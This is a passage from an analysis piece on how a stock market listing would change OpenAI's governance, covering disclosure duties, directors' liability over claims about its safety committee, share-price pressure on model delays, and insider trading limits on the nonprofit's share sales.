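The clearest benefit of a listing would be disclosure. A listed US company has to report its directors' pay and shareholdings, and transactions above $120,000 in which a director has a material interest. Readers would no longer have to piece together the Cerebras and Helion dealings from a lawsuit and a campaign's website. Anthropic published its trust agreement when it filed to go public, and OpenAI might have to publish more about the SSC's powers. Bracy's coalition has asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share offerings, to delay the listing until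 OpenAI fully discloses its governance risks. Bracy also warned that the SEC had proposed requiring less disclosure from highly valued companies.

A stock market listing would give OpenAI's directors a stronger personal reason to check what management tells them. Investors can sue the directors of a newly listed company over serious errors in its prospectus, and a director's main defence is to show that they made a reasonable investigation. If OpenAI told investors that the SSC closely reviewed every major model, the directors would need evidence that this was true. Kolter and Christiano know the committee best, but as observers they would not normally share that liability.

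Listing would also make the financial cost of caution visible every day. OpenAI's value now changes publicly only when it raises money or employees sell shares. After a listing, the share price could fall within minutes of a model being delayed, and the directors would see the loss to the nonprofit's own holding the same day. Employees could sell their shares more easily, so they might have less reason to revolt over one cancelled sale, as many did in 2023. But they would also see the value of their savings fall whenever the board slowed the company down.

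Insider trading law could also complicate the nonprofit's efforts to sell shares to pay for grants. The law generally forbids a shareholder from selling while it holds important information that the public lacks. If the SSC had privately decided to delay a major model, the nonprofit could not safely sell until OpenAI announced the delay. This would happen more often if the committee followed the company more closely. The nonprofit could largely avoid the problem by scheduling its sales long in advance, which would also make it harder for the directors to time a safety decision around the share price.
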